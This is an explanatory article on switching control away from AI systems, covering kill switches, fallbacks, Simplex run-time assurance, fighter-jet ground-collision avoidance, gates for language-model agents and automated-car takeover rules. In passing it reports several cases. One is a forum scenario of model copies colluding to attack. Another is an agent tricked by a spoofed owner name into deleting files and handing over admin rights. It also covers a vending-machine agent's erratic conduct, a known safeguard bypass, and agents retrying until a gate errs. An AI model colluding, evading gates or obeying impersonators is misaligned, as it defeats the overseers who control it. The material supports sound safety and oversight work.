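# Switching control away from an AI system: kill switches, fallback and the legal duty of human oversight

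## What switching control away from an AI means

A kill switch quickly stops an AI system, or cuts off its access to something, without relying on the system's own decisions. A control transfer passes the authority to decide and act from an AI system to a person or another system, temporarily or permanently. Both take an AI out of charge. The difference, which people often overlook, matters when the AI has been doing work that somebody needs, because a kill switch alone doesn't give anyone else the authority to continue it.

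임 (2026) reported in *새벽 3시 AI가 깨우는 삼성서울병원…데이터로 진료·수술 지연 '최소화'* that Samsung Medical Center in Seoul now manages its wards, operating rooms, examination equipment and staff through one AI-based system. The hospital built it to replace a way of working that relied on its staff's unwritten know-how. A similar system in another hospital could malfunction and hold a dozen surgical beds empty while patients wait on trolleys in the emergency department, and nobody might be able to see why.

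Turning the system off takes one command, which stops the odd bed assignments along with all the others. Patients keep arriving and porters keep carrying out instructions the system sent earlier, but no one is choosing beds. Moving the decisions elsewhere takes longer. A senior nurse needs an up-to-date list of beds, the authority to direct the wards, and some idea of which transfers are already under way. The nurse also needs to know how to do the work, and staff may have lost the skill if the hospital has automated it for years. The hospital can do either of these things without the other. It can shut the system down and put no one in its place, or it can give the nurse the decisions and leave the system running with nobody following its advice.

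The fallback is whatever takes over the task when the AI system no longer performs it: a person, a simpler system, an earlier version, or a safe stop. A safe stop puts the system in a safe state, in which people can leave it without it causing harm. A lawnmower is safe at a standstill, but a bed scheduler is not, and stopping a chemical plant may be the most dangerous choice of all. In *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies halt machines from escalators to AI agents, Perez (2026) notes that a running plant holds heat and pressure in check and that an abrupt halt can release them. Perez mainly argues that stopping is more than a device like a switch; it is an institution with rules about who acts and on what evidence.

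Transferring control also differs from sharing it. Some robots continuously mix the operator's commands with their own. *Flip Co-op* (2025), a study of control shared between people and machines, explains that a switching design instead involves an explicit decision about who has authority at a given time. Without that decision, the nurse may believe the system is still assigning beds when it has stopped, and then nobody assigns them. The nurse and the system may also both assign beds and send two patients to the same one.

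### From a single correction to a full shutdown

Between leaving the system alone and turning it off lie several measures. The table runs from the mildest to the most severe.

| Measure | What happens | What keeps running in the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Override | A person replaces or reverses a single output or action | The whole system; it assigns the next bed as before |
| Throttling | Someone limits how fast or how widely the system may act | The system, at ten assignments an hour or on one ward only |
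| Removing one capability | Someone withdraws one tool or permission | Everything else; the system still assigns beds but can no longer postpone operations |
| Pause | The system stops acting but keeps its place, so that it can resume | No new assignments; the queue waits |
| Takeover | A person assumes direct control over the task | The task, by hand; the system may go on giving advice |
| Switching to a backup | Another system takes over the task | The task, often less well, under simple rules or an earlier version |
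| Full shutdown | The whole AI system stops | The task only if a fallback exists |

Severity here means how much control the AI loses, and ranking by harm to patients would give a different order. A pause takes less control from the AI than a takeover does, but nobody assigns beds during a pause, so an hour-long pause may harm patients more than a whole night with an experienced nurse assigning beds.

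Designers have proposed similar ladders for AI agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out long tasks with little supervision. *AGENTSAFE* (2025), a governance framework by Khan, Joyce and Habiba, starts with throttling individual tool calls, then pauses the agent, then isolates it from sensitive resources, and reserves an irreversible kill switch for critical cases. In its hospital example, an agent that tries to open the records of patients outside a clinician's care is put into a restricted mode. It can still summarise the charts it has permission to read, but it cannot run new queries or change data. The framework also calls for a promised stopping time for each deployment, and gives as an illustration, not a measured result, a halt within 200 milliseconds in at least 99.9 per cent of cases.

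Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, add redirection, in which a person gives the agent a new course mid-task without ending the whole workflow. In their division of responsibilities, developers build the controls outside the agent's own reasoning, deployers decide how bad things must get before someone uses them, and whoever controls the environment in which the agent runs reverses the agent's effects where necessary. In the EU AI Act, the provider is the body that develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and the deployer is the body that uses it under its own authority.

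That last job exists because a stop often catches an action in progress, which is a step that an AI agent has begun but not finished, such as a payment or file change. In the hospital, it might be a swap in which one patient has left the bed and the other has not yet reached it. Somebody has to decide whether to finish the swap or undo it, and no measure in the table settles that. Perez points out that a stop also does not undo what the system has already completed elsewhere, such as messages sent and orders placed.

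Anthropic used two of these measures on one model within days. When it released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, filters diverted only requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker backup model. On June 12, Anthropic withdrew the model from everyone because a US government directive required it to bar foreign nationals and it could not sort its users by nationality. Perez records that access returned in stages, ending on July 1, after Anthropic had trained a new filter to block a known way around its safeguards.

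### Ability, authority and duty

A hospital's emergency plan might state that the duty manager "can" switch off the bed scheduler. Here "can" combines three claims. The first is technical ability, meaning that the manager has a working control that reaches the system. The second is authority, a right to use the control under law, contract or house rules. The third is a duty to use it, with blame for failing to. A law that requires a "stop" button, as the EU AI Act does for high-risk systems, secures the ability but does not by itself specify when to press it.

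People can fail to stop a machine when they have the ability and authority to do so but it isn't their job. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Anyone could press the marked stop button beside the escalator, but Perez recounts that riders passed for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped it. The man died ten days later.

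The pilots of two Boeing 737 Max aircraft were responsible for flying them but could not take control from the automation. It kept pushing the nose down despite their persistent efforts to override it, and 346 people died in the two crashes. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) cites the crashes in support of the rule that people who are responsible for a system's outputs must be able to take full control of it.

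*Meaningful human control* (2021), a paper on design properties that keep people in charge of AI, puts the relation as an ordering:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

People should be responsible only for what they have the authority to control, and should have authority only over what they are able to control. Many companies just name a human as the final authority, which is not enough. The driver of a fully autonomous car may have the right to take the wheel but have lost track of the road, or have lost the skill to drive through lack of practice. The same can happen to a manager who has the final say on hiring.

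Perez offers a first count of how often each piece is missing. Two language models from rival laboratories coded some 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. Nothing stopped the system in about 80 per cent of the 1,213 cases that Perez kept. Where a stop was possible but did not happen, the missing piece was mostly legal authority for deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, and mostly technical ability for physical harms and AI agents. The 80 per cent figure probably overstates the rate of failure, because a system that someone switches off before it does damage is unlikely to enter the database. The same problem seems to partly affect the split between authority and ability, but the split still suggests that better switches alone would not change the outcome in many cases.

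The person or firm behind an AI agent can also revoke its authority to act for them, which *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for the legal infrastructure of AI agents, calls a "legal kill switch". Removing the agent's access is a separate, technical step, so the agent might keep a working login after losing the right to use it. Where revocation would cause significant loss, the proposal calls for narrowing the agent's scope instead, on terms the parties have agreed in advance.

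An agent that accepts stop commands also needs a way to check who sent them. In a case that Shapira and colleagues documented and Perez retells, a stranger got an agent to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over its administrator privileges just by changing his display name to match the owner's.

### Four questions about any switch

What an arrangement for switching control provides depends on who may switch, at what stage, what control passes to, and how it returns. This applies to cars, trading desks and hospitals alike.

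The monitor is the person or component that watches an AI system and checks whether the condition for switching control away from it is met. Some monitors make the switch themselves, while others only raise an alarm. Sometimes the AI system itself issues a takeover request, a signal that a person must take control within a set time.

A person can take control from an AI before an action, during it, or after harm appears. If a nurse approves every transfer before it happens, the approvals cause delays of minutes but prevent most of the bad transfers. If the nurse steps in during a transfer, someone has to deal with a partly completed move. After harm appears, the nurse can return a patient to the right ward but cannot undo the six hours the patient spent on a trolley.

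The fallback that takes over from an AI is easy to neglect, because on most days nobody needs it. Perez finds that neither existing rules on business continuity nor the new AI laws require hospitals, banks or utilities to keep essential services running when their AI is interrupted. American rules for health data, for example, cover emergency operations and recovery, but do not require the capacity to deliver care without AI.

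Handback is the return of control to the AI system after a control transfer. A nurse who has run the beds by hand overnight has made dozens of decisions that the system has no record of. Before the system restarts, someone must enter those decisions and judge that the fault is gone. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found that seven contain binding requirements on stopping, but none fully specifies when operation may resume.

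### Triggers and conditions nobody planned for

Switching control depends on somebody noticing when to switch. This is usually handled with a trigger, a condition written in advance that starts the transfer. The hospital might decide that the nurse takes over whenever a patient waits more than four hours. That rule catches long waits, but it doesn't help if the system keeps every wait under four hours by moving sleeping patients from ward to ward all night.

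Real systems fail in stranger ways that are hard to anticipate. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a routine evaluation in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine. Claude repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost, offered to deliver products in person wearing a blue blazer and a red tie, and tried to contact company security when told that it was a computer program. A later version, at the offices of the Wall Street Journal, lost over $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. A careful shopkeeper might have written a trigger for sales below cost, but it is hard to imagine anyone writing one for an offer to deliver products in a blazer.

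Other failures have no single moment at which to switch. An assistant may drift beyond its task one reasonable step at a time, and no single step would justify a stop. Some evidence suggests that software can catch this. Dhodapkar and Pishori, whose work Perez cites, built a simple monitor that detected 94.7 per cent of violations, on average 3.7 steps ahead. But researchers can score a monitor only on violations they have defined, so we can infer little from this result about violations nobody thought of.

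One way around the problem is to list the conditions in which the AI may run, and switch whenever circumstances fall outside them. This catches a flood or a power cut even if no one named it as a trigger, but it misses odd behaviour in normal conditions, which is the hospital's problem. The other way is to let a person decide when to switch, using only their judgement. People can recognise trouble that no rule describes, but they are slow to act on it, even when a rule requires them to. Pilots must break off an unstable landing approach and go around, but they do so in only about 3 per cent of cases, according to a Flight Safety Foundation study that Perez cites.

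### Two early proposals for fallback without a halt

The *AI Mode Switcher* is a design pattern, or reusable solution for software architects, from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. It gives users or operators a control that turns the AI component on and off while the rest of the product keeps running. The person using the system can then choose at the time which decisions the AI should make, so the architect doesn't have to choose in advance. CSIRO likens the control to a kill switch and combines it with other safeguards. In critical situations, an expert approves or overrides a decision before the system carries it out. Afterwards, a fallback mechanism can return the system to its state before the decision, which is a narrower use of "fallback" than the one above. A built-in guard lets the AI run only within predefined conditions, and users can report complaints and near misses.

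The pattern has two stated drawbacks. With the AI off, performance depends heavily on the quality of the non-AI parts. In a system that works in real time or close to it, performance may also suffer if someone keeps switching the AI on and off. The second drawback is a concern for all three of the pattern's listed known uses (Tesla's Autopilot, Waymo's self-driving cars and a Baidu minibus) because they involve driving in traffic. Each example relies on a person on board who is ready to drive.

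The other proposal appeared on an internet forum. Its author had spent about fifteen hours on it and asked readers to treat it as tentative. Under it, regulators would require providers of widely deployed AI to build and test a fallback in advance, much as hospitals must have backup power. The author argues that everyone will hesitate to turn off a dangerous model if doing so would also stop fraud checks and medication dosing. The author also argues that providers will tend to underinvest in a backup, because they keep the profits of normal operation while others would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe.

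In the author's worked example, GPT-5, then a future model, guards a company's network against attacks. OpenAI receives credible reports that copies of the model are colluding to launch an attack of their own. It notifies its customers and immediately routes their requests to the older GPT-4, with the prompts reformatted to suit it. The company adds human security experts on call. GPT-5 returns once OpenAI has stopped and analysed the threat and made repairs. At least on paper, the example covers all four questions: the provider makes the switch, a credible report triggers it, an earlier version takes over, and control returns after the repair.

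The proposal leaves serious problems unsolved, most of which its author raised. A trick that works on the new model may also work on the old one. If several generations of models turn out to be untrustworthy, the last safe one may be too weak for the work. Some services cannot be down for even a few seconds, so their backups would need computers kept idle. Rerouting requests also does not stop a model already running on servers outside the provider's control.

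The proposals also differ on who should pay for the fallback. The forum proposal puts the cost on the AI's provider, whereas Perez would require the hospital, bank or utility to sustain a defined minimum of service, enough to triage patients or authorise payments. For the bed scheduler, the two arrangements would cover different faults. An older model at the provider helps if the fault lies in the newer model. If the fault lies in the hospital's own bed records, the older model will read the same bad records, and someone will have to walk the wards and count the beds.

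## Automatic switching to a verified backup controller

A nurse or duty manager can take over only after somebody has noticed a fault. In the Simplex architecture, software monitors a capable but unverified controller and switches to a simple, verified one before anything goes wrong. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, set out the idea in a 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), it was originally meant to let engineers test new controllers on dangerous equipment and update control software while the equipment ran. Engineers now also use it with neural networks, which they usually cannot verify in full.

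Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with two sorting programs. BubbleSort is slow but has been proven correct, while the other program is fast but nobody has managed to verify it. The fast program runs first. It may reorder the items but not change, add or delete any, and it must finish within the promised time. A small checker then reads through the list once to confirm that it is in order. If the list fails the check or time runs out, BubbleSort does the sorting, so the output is always correct even if the fast program is faulty.

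A moving machine is harder to check, because there is often no way to tell whether a single command, such as one small movement of an aircraft's tail, is correct. Sha uses an easier check: whether the simple controller could still control the machine after the command. The system rejects any command that might lead to instability and accepts the rest without proof that they are correct. On the Boeing 777, sophisticated software written for that aircraft is normally in control. The secondary software uses control laws from the older 747, which airlines had flown for over 25 years. The new software should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the old laws can handle.

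### Which states the backup can rescue

Control engineers call the machine being controlled the plant. Its state is its condition at a given moment, such as its position and speed. A state is admissible if it breaks no safety limit, even if it is too late to avoid breaking one. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) give the example of a car moving at 100 miles per hour toward a wall two feet away. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash.

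The recoverable set consists of the admissible states from which the backup can keep the plant safe from then on. Hobbs and colleagues call it the safe set because, in an admissible state outside it, no accident has happened yet but the backup can't guarantee to prevent one. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) notes that the set accounts for the plant's inertia, so that the backup has enough time to act.

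Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, give a formal definition. Let f(s, a) be the state that follows when a controller takes action a in state s, and let β(s) be the action that the backup would take. The recoverable set R is the largest set that contains no unsafe state and satisfies

s ∈ R ⇒ f(s, β(s)) ∈ R

If the plant is in the set and the backup acts, the plant is still in the set one step later. The set depends on the backup, so a vehicle with better brakes has a larger set.

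The monitor therefore lets the capable controller act only if every state the plant could reach before the next check is recoverable. Otherwise, the backup takes over at once. If the plant starts in the recoverable set, it stays there, because at every check either the capable controller's next step cannot take it out or the backup acts and keeps it in. This argument holds however the capable controller works, whether it is a neural network, a human pilot or a random number generator.

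Suppose an AI drives a vehicle straight towards a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s, or 72 km/h. The monitor checks every 0.1 seconds. The vehicle can accelerate at 2 m/s² and brake at 6 m/s², and the backup simply brakes as hard as it can. The monitor has to assume the worst, which is that the AI accelerates fully until the next check:

- Distance covered before the next check: 20 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² ≈ 2.0 m
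- Speed at the next check: 20 + 2 × 0.1 = 20.2 m/s
- Distance then needed to stop: 20.2² ÷ (2 × 6) ≈ 34.0 m

The backup must therefore take over about 36 m from the obstacle. At 37 m the AI may drive on for another tenth of a second, but at 35 m the backup must brake immediately. If the system checked only once a second, the backup would have to take over at about 61 m.

Replacing the automatic brake with a person makes a much bigger difference. If the person needs 10 seconds to take over and the vehicle holds its speed meanwhile, it travels 200 m before the person brakes and another 33.3 m before it stops. An AI with only that fallback would need about 233 m of clear road ahead, which would rule it out on most city streets.

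School physics is enough to find the recoverable set for a vehicle approaching a wall. Engineers can rarely work it out exactly for an aircraft, so they underestimate it to be safe. This reduces performance, because the backup then takes over in states where the AI was doing no harm. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) treats the engineers' description of what the backup can recover from as the main constraint on switching, because the switching rule can be only as good as that description.

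An alternative is to simulate the backup at every check. The monitor computes where the AI's proposed action would leave the plant, simulates the backup from there, and tests whether it reaches a state known to be safe, such as a standstill. This takes more computing during operation, and the forecasts become less reliable the further ahead they run. However, it requires verifying the checker but not the backup itself. Hobbs and colleagues explain that the system can store the last escape route that passed the check and follow it whenever the backup fails to find a new one.

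### Giving control back

Phan and colleagues note that in the original Simplex design, a controller that proposed an unrecoverable action stayed disabled until someone re-enabled it by hand. That rule is sensible for testing new software but wasteful for a delivery robot that came too close to one bin.

Returning control to the AI as soon as the danger passes causes a different problem, which engineers call chatter, where control keeps switching back and forth. Suppose the monitor applies the 36 m limit to a lorry ahead, and the AI keeps trying to follow the lorry at 35 m. The backup brakes hard and the gap widens. The AI then regains control and closes the gap, so the backup brakes again. Hobbs and colleagues warn that chatter can wear out the machinery that moves the controls, interrupt other components and give passengers an unpleasant ride.

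The usual remedy is a second, stricter threshold for returning control to the AI. The backup might take over at 36 m but return control only when the road is clear for 60 m, so that the AI has room before it can reach the limit again. Engineers call the gap between the two thresholds hysteresis. A time condition can have a similar effect. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the monitor returns control only after the vehicle has settled under the backup.

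Other designs avoid chatter by replacing each unsafe command with the nearest safe one instead of switching controllers. A car near the edge of its lane, for example, gets a slight correction instead of full braking. Because the AI keeps doing the task, this is a continual override rather than a transfer of control.

Neural Simplex, designed by Phan and colleagues, adds a rule for returning control to the AI and a way to retrain it while the backup is in charge. They tested the design on a simulated rover that must reach a target among twelve round obstacles. At top speed, the monitor switches from the rover's neural network to the backup when the network's next step would bring the rover within 0.41 m of an obstacle. It returns control only when there are no obstacles within 0.81 m. The extra 0.4 m equals five steps at top speed, which prevents another switch from following immediately.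 For a simulated artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with diabetes, the monitor instead simulates the network's actions over the next ten time units and returns control if they would not cause another switch.

Phan and colleagues stress that the choice of handback rule does not affect safety, because the monitor keeps checking after control returns. A bad rule only makes the backup step in more often.

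While the backup drives, the neural network trains in "shadow mode" to make it less likely to repeat its mistake after regaining control. It keeps proposing actions, which are not carried out, and a simulator predicts where each one would have led. The network receives a large penalty for any action that would have taken the system outside the recoverable set, and a reward for good performance otherwise.

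The researchers started the rover from 10,000 random positions, and the backup had to take over in 456 runs. This produced about 71,000 retraining updates. They then tested the original and retrained networks without the backup from the same 1,000 starting positions. Runs in which the network proposed an unrecoverable action fell from 100 to 8, and runs that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. Three million further samples of ordinary training helped less than those 71,000 updates, probably because the updates concentrated on situations the rover met.

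In the pancreas experiment, the network proposed an unrecoverable dose in all 1,000 test runs before retraining and in none afterwards. This looks even better than the rover result, but the researchers had deliberately undertrained the pancreas network. Both experiments ran in simulation, and the rover's obstacles never moved, so they provide little evidence about how retraining would work in a changing environment.

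An AI trained behind a safety system may not learn what it is doing wrong if it sees only the system's corrections. In a side experiment, the researchers trained networks to balance a pole. In one version, the safety system replaced every unrecoverable action with a recoverable one, and the network learned only from the corrected action. Those networks went on to propose unrecoverable actions in all 1,000 test runs. Networks penalized for their own bad actions proposed none.

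### Automatic ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

The US Air Force has used such a switch for more than a decade in its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes control from a pilot rather than an AI. Here the pilot is the capable but unverified controller. Weber (2024) reports in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* that the Air Force Research Laboratory, Lockheed Martin and NASA developed the system together. It is meant to prevent crashes in which a pilot flies a controllable aircraft into the ground, which account for 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths.

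In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues recount that his instructor radioed him three times from another aircraft to recover, while an automatic voice warning to pull up played in the cockpit. The pilot was unconscious and could not respond. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then levelled the wings, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

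The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if the backup began its recovery now, and compares that path with a digital terrain map plus a safety buffer. If the two intersect, the system takes over. On the F-16, the backup has a single manoeuvre, which is to roll the wings level and pull up at 5 g. Pilots learn the same manoeuvre in training, which helped them trust the system.

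The system returns control to the pilot as soon as it determines that the aircraft will clear the terrain. It does not check the pilot's condition, so a pilot who is still unconscious would get control back and would then depend on the system taking over again.

The developers of the collision-avoidance system ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second and preventing collisions third. A system that interferes may end up preventing no collisions, because pilots can turn it off. One pilot told researchers that a single false activation, in which the aircraft pulled up for no reason, would probably lead pilots to do so.

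The developers therefore needed to know how late the system could act. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. The developers decided not to count an activation as a nuisance if less than 1.5 seconds remained before a recovery would scrape the ground, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up. Acting this late avoids unnecessary activations but raises the risk of acting too late. Hobbs and colleagues point out that designers of lift doors accept unnecessary activations instead, because reopening for nobody does much less harm than closing on somebody.

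Auto GCAS also does not interfere with landing or aerial refuelling. It can take control without the pilot's approval, but a conscious pilot can override it by interrupting the recovery or switching the system off. Pilots can also start a recovery manually or choose smaller buffers for low flying.

On its undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the Air Force Research Laboratory credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, and says it can prevent 98 per cent of fatal F-16 crashes into terrain. EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* gives a higher count of aircraft saved, 12 F-16s and three F-22s. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet* treats only one of the F-22 cases as completely confirmed, in which a disoriented pilot lost control over Alaska in 2020. These counts are good evidence that the system saves pilots, but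 none of them includes unnecessary activations.

Other air forces want automatic crash avoidance too. On December 2, 2026, Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* reported that Israel's defence ministry had signed a contract worth tens of millions of dollars to fit the country's F-16s with a system that takes over to prevent a crash, even if the pilot is unconscious.

### The aviation standard

Designers of commercial aircraft must show that an aircraft stays safe under any failure expected more than about once in a billion flight hours. It is hard to see how anyone could test a large neural network enough to show that. Standard F3269, from the standards body ASTM, offers a way to avoid this problem. The 2017 version, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior*, applied only to unmanned aircraft, a restriction dropped in the 2021 version, *Standard Practice for Methods to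 Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*.

*Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* covers run-time assurance, in which a monitor and a backup keep an untrusted function within safe limits. It presents this as an alternative to design-time assurance, in which engineers establish before flight that the function itself is safe. With run-time assurance, an aircraft maker could use a complex function, or a commercial product not developed to aerospace standards, if the parts around it can contain its mistakes. The standard's scope, as published by AI Standards Hub, requires those parts to meet whatever level of assurance a safety assessment sets.

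F3269 also provides for several backups side by side. An aircraft might have one for avoiding the ground, another for avoiding other aircraft, and a third for staying out of forbidden airspace. When two of these dangers arise at once, the system Hobbs and colleagues describe deals with the more urgent one first, as a human pilot would, so the aircraft may enter forbidden airspace while climbing away from a hill. A single combined backup could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both dangers, but it takes much more time and money to build. The more backups an aircraft has, the more its safety depends on the component that chooses among them.

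### What the guarantee depends on

The Simplex guarantee covers any mistake by the capable controller, but it holds only if everything else works. In particular, the monitor needs an accurate model of the plant, a good measurement of its state, and a backup that is always available.

*Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) describes a vehicle that moves from dry asphalt onto a slippery patch. In the braking example, suppose the patch cuts the available braking from 6 m/s² to 3 m/s². The monitor switches 36 m from the obstacle, as designed, and the vehicle hits it at about 14 m/s. The monitor needed to switch at 70 m. Damage to the machine has a similar effect. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, in *RSimplex*, warn that the original design may fail after a physical fault because the machine no longer behaves as the model predicts.

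The measurement can also fail. Hobbs and colleagues note that a broken navigation system could cause Auto GCAS to roll an aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The developers addressed this by blocking the automatic recovery whenever a subsystem it depends on has failed. This prevents the backup from causing a disaster, but leaves the pilot unprotected while the recovery is blocked.

The backup and monitor must also keep running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If the operating system crashes and stops the backup, the guarantee no longer holds. Sha asks engineers to verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple part, that the simple part always runs on time, and that it works despite every fault they have planned for. Engineers also need to check shared sensors,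 processors and power supplies, since one failure could disable both controllers.

Even a working backup may be able to do little. The backup in the artificial pancreas can only turn off the insulin pump. It can't remove insulin that the patient has already received, so the monitor has to detect an overdose before the pump delivers it.

### Language-model agents

How much of this applies to a language model depends mainly on what the model controls. Two recent designs add language models to systems whose plant and backup are already familiar. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes Simplex as the last line of defence for machines that contain foundation models, the large general-purpose models that include language models. If such a model chooses a drone's route, the drone still obeys the same physics, its sensors still measure position and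 speed, and landing is still a possible backup. *GURU* (2026) applies the same pattern at several levels of an engineering system, with a rules engine that selects between learned agents and conventional, validated software such as a collision-avoidance algorithm.

This approach is harder to apply to an agent that pays invoices or edits a company's files. No equation predicts what follows when the agent emails a supplier, so the monitor cannot list every state the email might lead to. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) describes a gate for AI agents that propose changes to cloud computing systems. The gate can strictly enforce the approval procedure, but it can give only probabilistic assurance that a change makes sense. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for testing language models' advice to industrial operators, borrows the separation between an untrusted adviser and an independent check,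 but explicitly does not claim the formal guarantees of a verified system.

The agent's state is hard to observe too. Suppose the company's records look the same whether or not a supplier has already received its money. Paying is right in one case and wrong in the other. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove a limit on any gate in this position:

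α + β + δ ≥ 1

Here α is the risk that the gate approves a bad action, β is how often it withholds approval from a good one, and δ measures how well the available evidence separates the two cases, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). If δ is 0.1 and the company tolerates a 1 per cent risk of approving a wrong payment, β must be at least 0.89, which means the gate would block at least 89 per cent of the payments it should allow. The company can relax this limit with better records, but not with a better language model.

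Wan and colleagues also show how a gate can fail when an agent keeps trying. Suppose a gate wrongly approves 5 per cent of bad actions, and an agent proposes bad actions until one passes. If the gate's errors are independent, the chance that a bad action gets through is 40 per cent after ten attempts and 92 per cent after fifty. This can happen without malice, because developers routinely have language models retry or generate several candidates. Retrying adds no risk if the gate makes the same error every time, but a designer can't assume this.

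Their remedy is for the gate to decide which actions are acceptable before it sees any proposal. The agent then cannot increase the chance that the list of acceptable actions contains a bad one by trying again. If the fallback is certified and the agent cannot bypass the gate, the guarantee survives any change of model, even in the middle of a task. That would be valuable for companies that replace their models every few months. But the risks at each step add up. With a risk of one in 10,000 per step, the guarantee for a task of 1,000 steps allows up to a 10 per cent chance of a violation, plus any risk that remains in the fallback. The guarantee is also void if even one forgotten password lets the agent act without the gate.

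The backup is probably the hardest part to supply. A plain stop leaves actions in progress. An earlier version of the model may share the newer one's faults, and it is not a verified backup in Sha's sense. *GURU* notes that nuclear engineers use backups of a different design to guard against software faults common to every identical copy. For open-ended office work, the only backup of a different design may be a person, who would take a long time to take over, as in the braking example.

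Narrowing the task helps with all of these problems. An agent that can edit only one database, with complete records and saved earlier versions, comes much closer to meeting the conditions. Sha's fast sorting program was safe partly because it could only rearrange a list, and its output was easy to check. If somebody can easily check an agent's work before using it, the agent may not need a model of the plant.

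The hospital bed scheduler falls in between. Its recoverable set might be the states in which a nurse following a simple rule could still find every emergency patient a bed within four hours. The monitor could hand control to the nurse before the free beds ran too low. To do this, the monitor would need accurate bed records and a forecast of patient arrivals, and a coach crash would make that forecast wrong.

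## Automated cars: takeover requests and safe stops

When an automated car cannot continue, it can hand over to the person in the driving seat or bring itself to a stop, depending on its level of automation. The usual scale, J3016 from the engineering body SAE International, runs from level 0 to 5. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and step in without being prompted. At level 3, the car does all the driving in certain conditions. The driver may look away, but must take over when the car issues a takeover request. At level 4, the car must provide its own fallback, so it can drive with nobody on board.

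Such a car ends up in what J3016 calls the minimal risk condition, a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash when the car cannot or should not finish its trip. The name is misleading because, as Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the risk need not be minimal in any objective sense. Koopman also notes that J3016 does not claim to be a safety standard. Stops on the hard shoulder and in the middle of a junction may both count as minimal risk conditions.

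The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith has pushed for four years to add a minimum requirement to the definition. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he writes that a car arguably belongs at level 3 if it pauses in a live lane to wait for remote help where a human driver would not pause. Such a car still depends on a person, though that person is in an office.

### The rules for a takeover

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) describes in detail how a takeover must work. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane and control its speed on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between opposing directions. The United Nations lists 57 parties to the regulation, which came into force in January 2021. The original version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h. Since January 2023 the limit has been 130 km/h, but a system that goes faster than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes on its way to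 a safe stop.

The car must issue a takeover request whenever it can no longer meet the conditions for automated driving. For a planned event, such as the driver's motorway exit, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before the exit if nobody responds. For an unplanned event, such as roadworks, bad weather or a load falling from a lorry, it must come as soon as the car detects the problem. Under the regulation, "unplanned" events are those assumed to be very likely to happen at some point, so the manufacturer must still anticipate them. A fault in the system also requires an immediate request.

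The car also monitors the driver. It must issue a takeover request if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. It also checks for signs that the driver is available, such as blinking, head movements or use of the controls. If it finds fewer than two such signs in the last 30 seconds, it gives a warning, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it issues a takeover request.

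The table shows what happens if nobody responds. The distances are for a car that stays at 130 km/h until it begins the stop, then brakes at 4 m/s², the most the regulation normally allows for this manoeuvre.

| Time since the request | What the car does | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Gives a visual warning with a sound or vibration, and suspends films and other entertainment on its own screens | 0 m |
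| 4 seconds at the latest | Escalates the warning, which must now include vibration | 144 m |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Turns on the hazard lights and starts to stop | 361 m |
| About 19 seconds | Comes to a standstill | 524 m |

A driver who falls asleep could therefore travel for 55 seconds, or about 2 km, before the car begins to brake, even if it brakes as soon as it is permitted to. The automated system keeps driving throughout, which reduces the danger. It can slow down and must still avoid obstacles, whereas the vehicle in the earlier braking example held its speed for the 10 seconds a person needed to take over.

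The regulation also does not rely on the driver in an emergency. If braking at less than 5 m/s² would not prevent a collision, the car must act itself, with full braking if necessary. It may delay giving up control until the danger has passed. The driver is the fallback for problems that leave at least ten seconds to respond. If the car or its automated system has a severe fault, however, the car may start its stop immediately.

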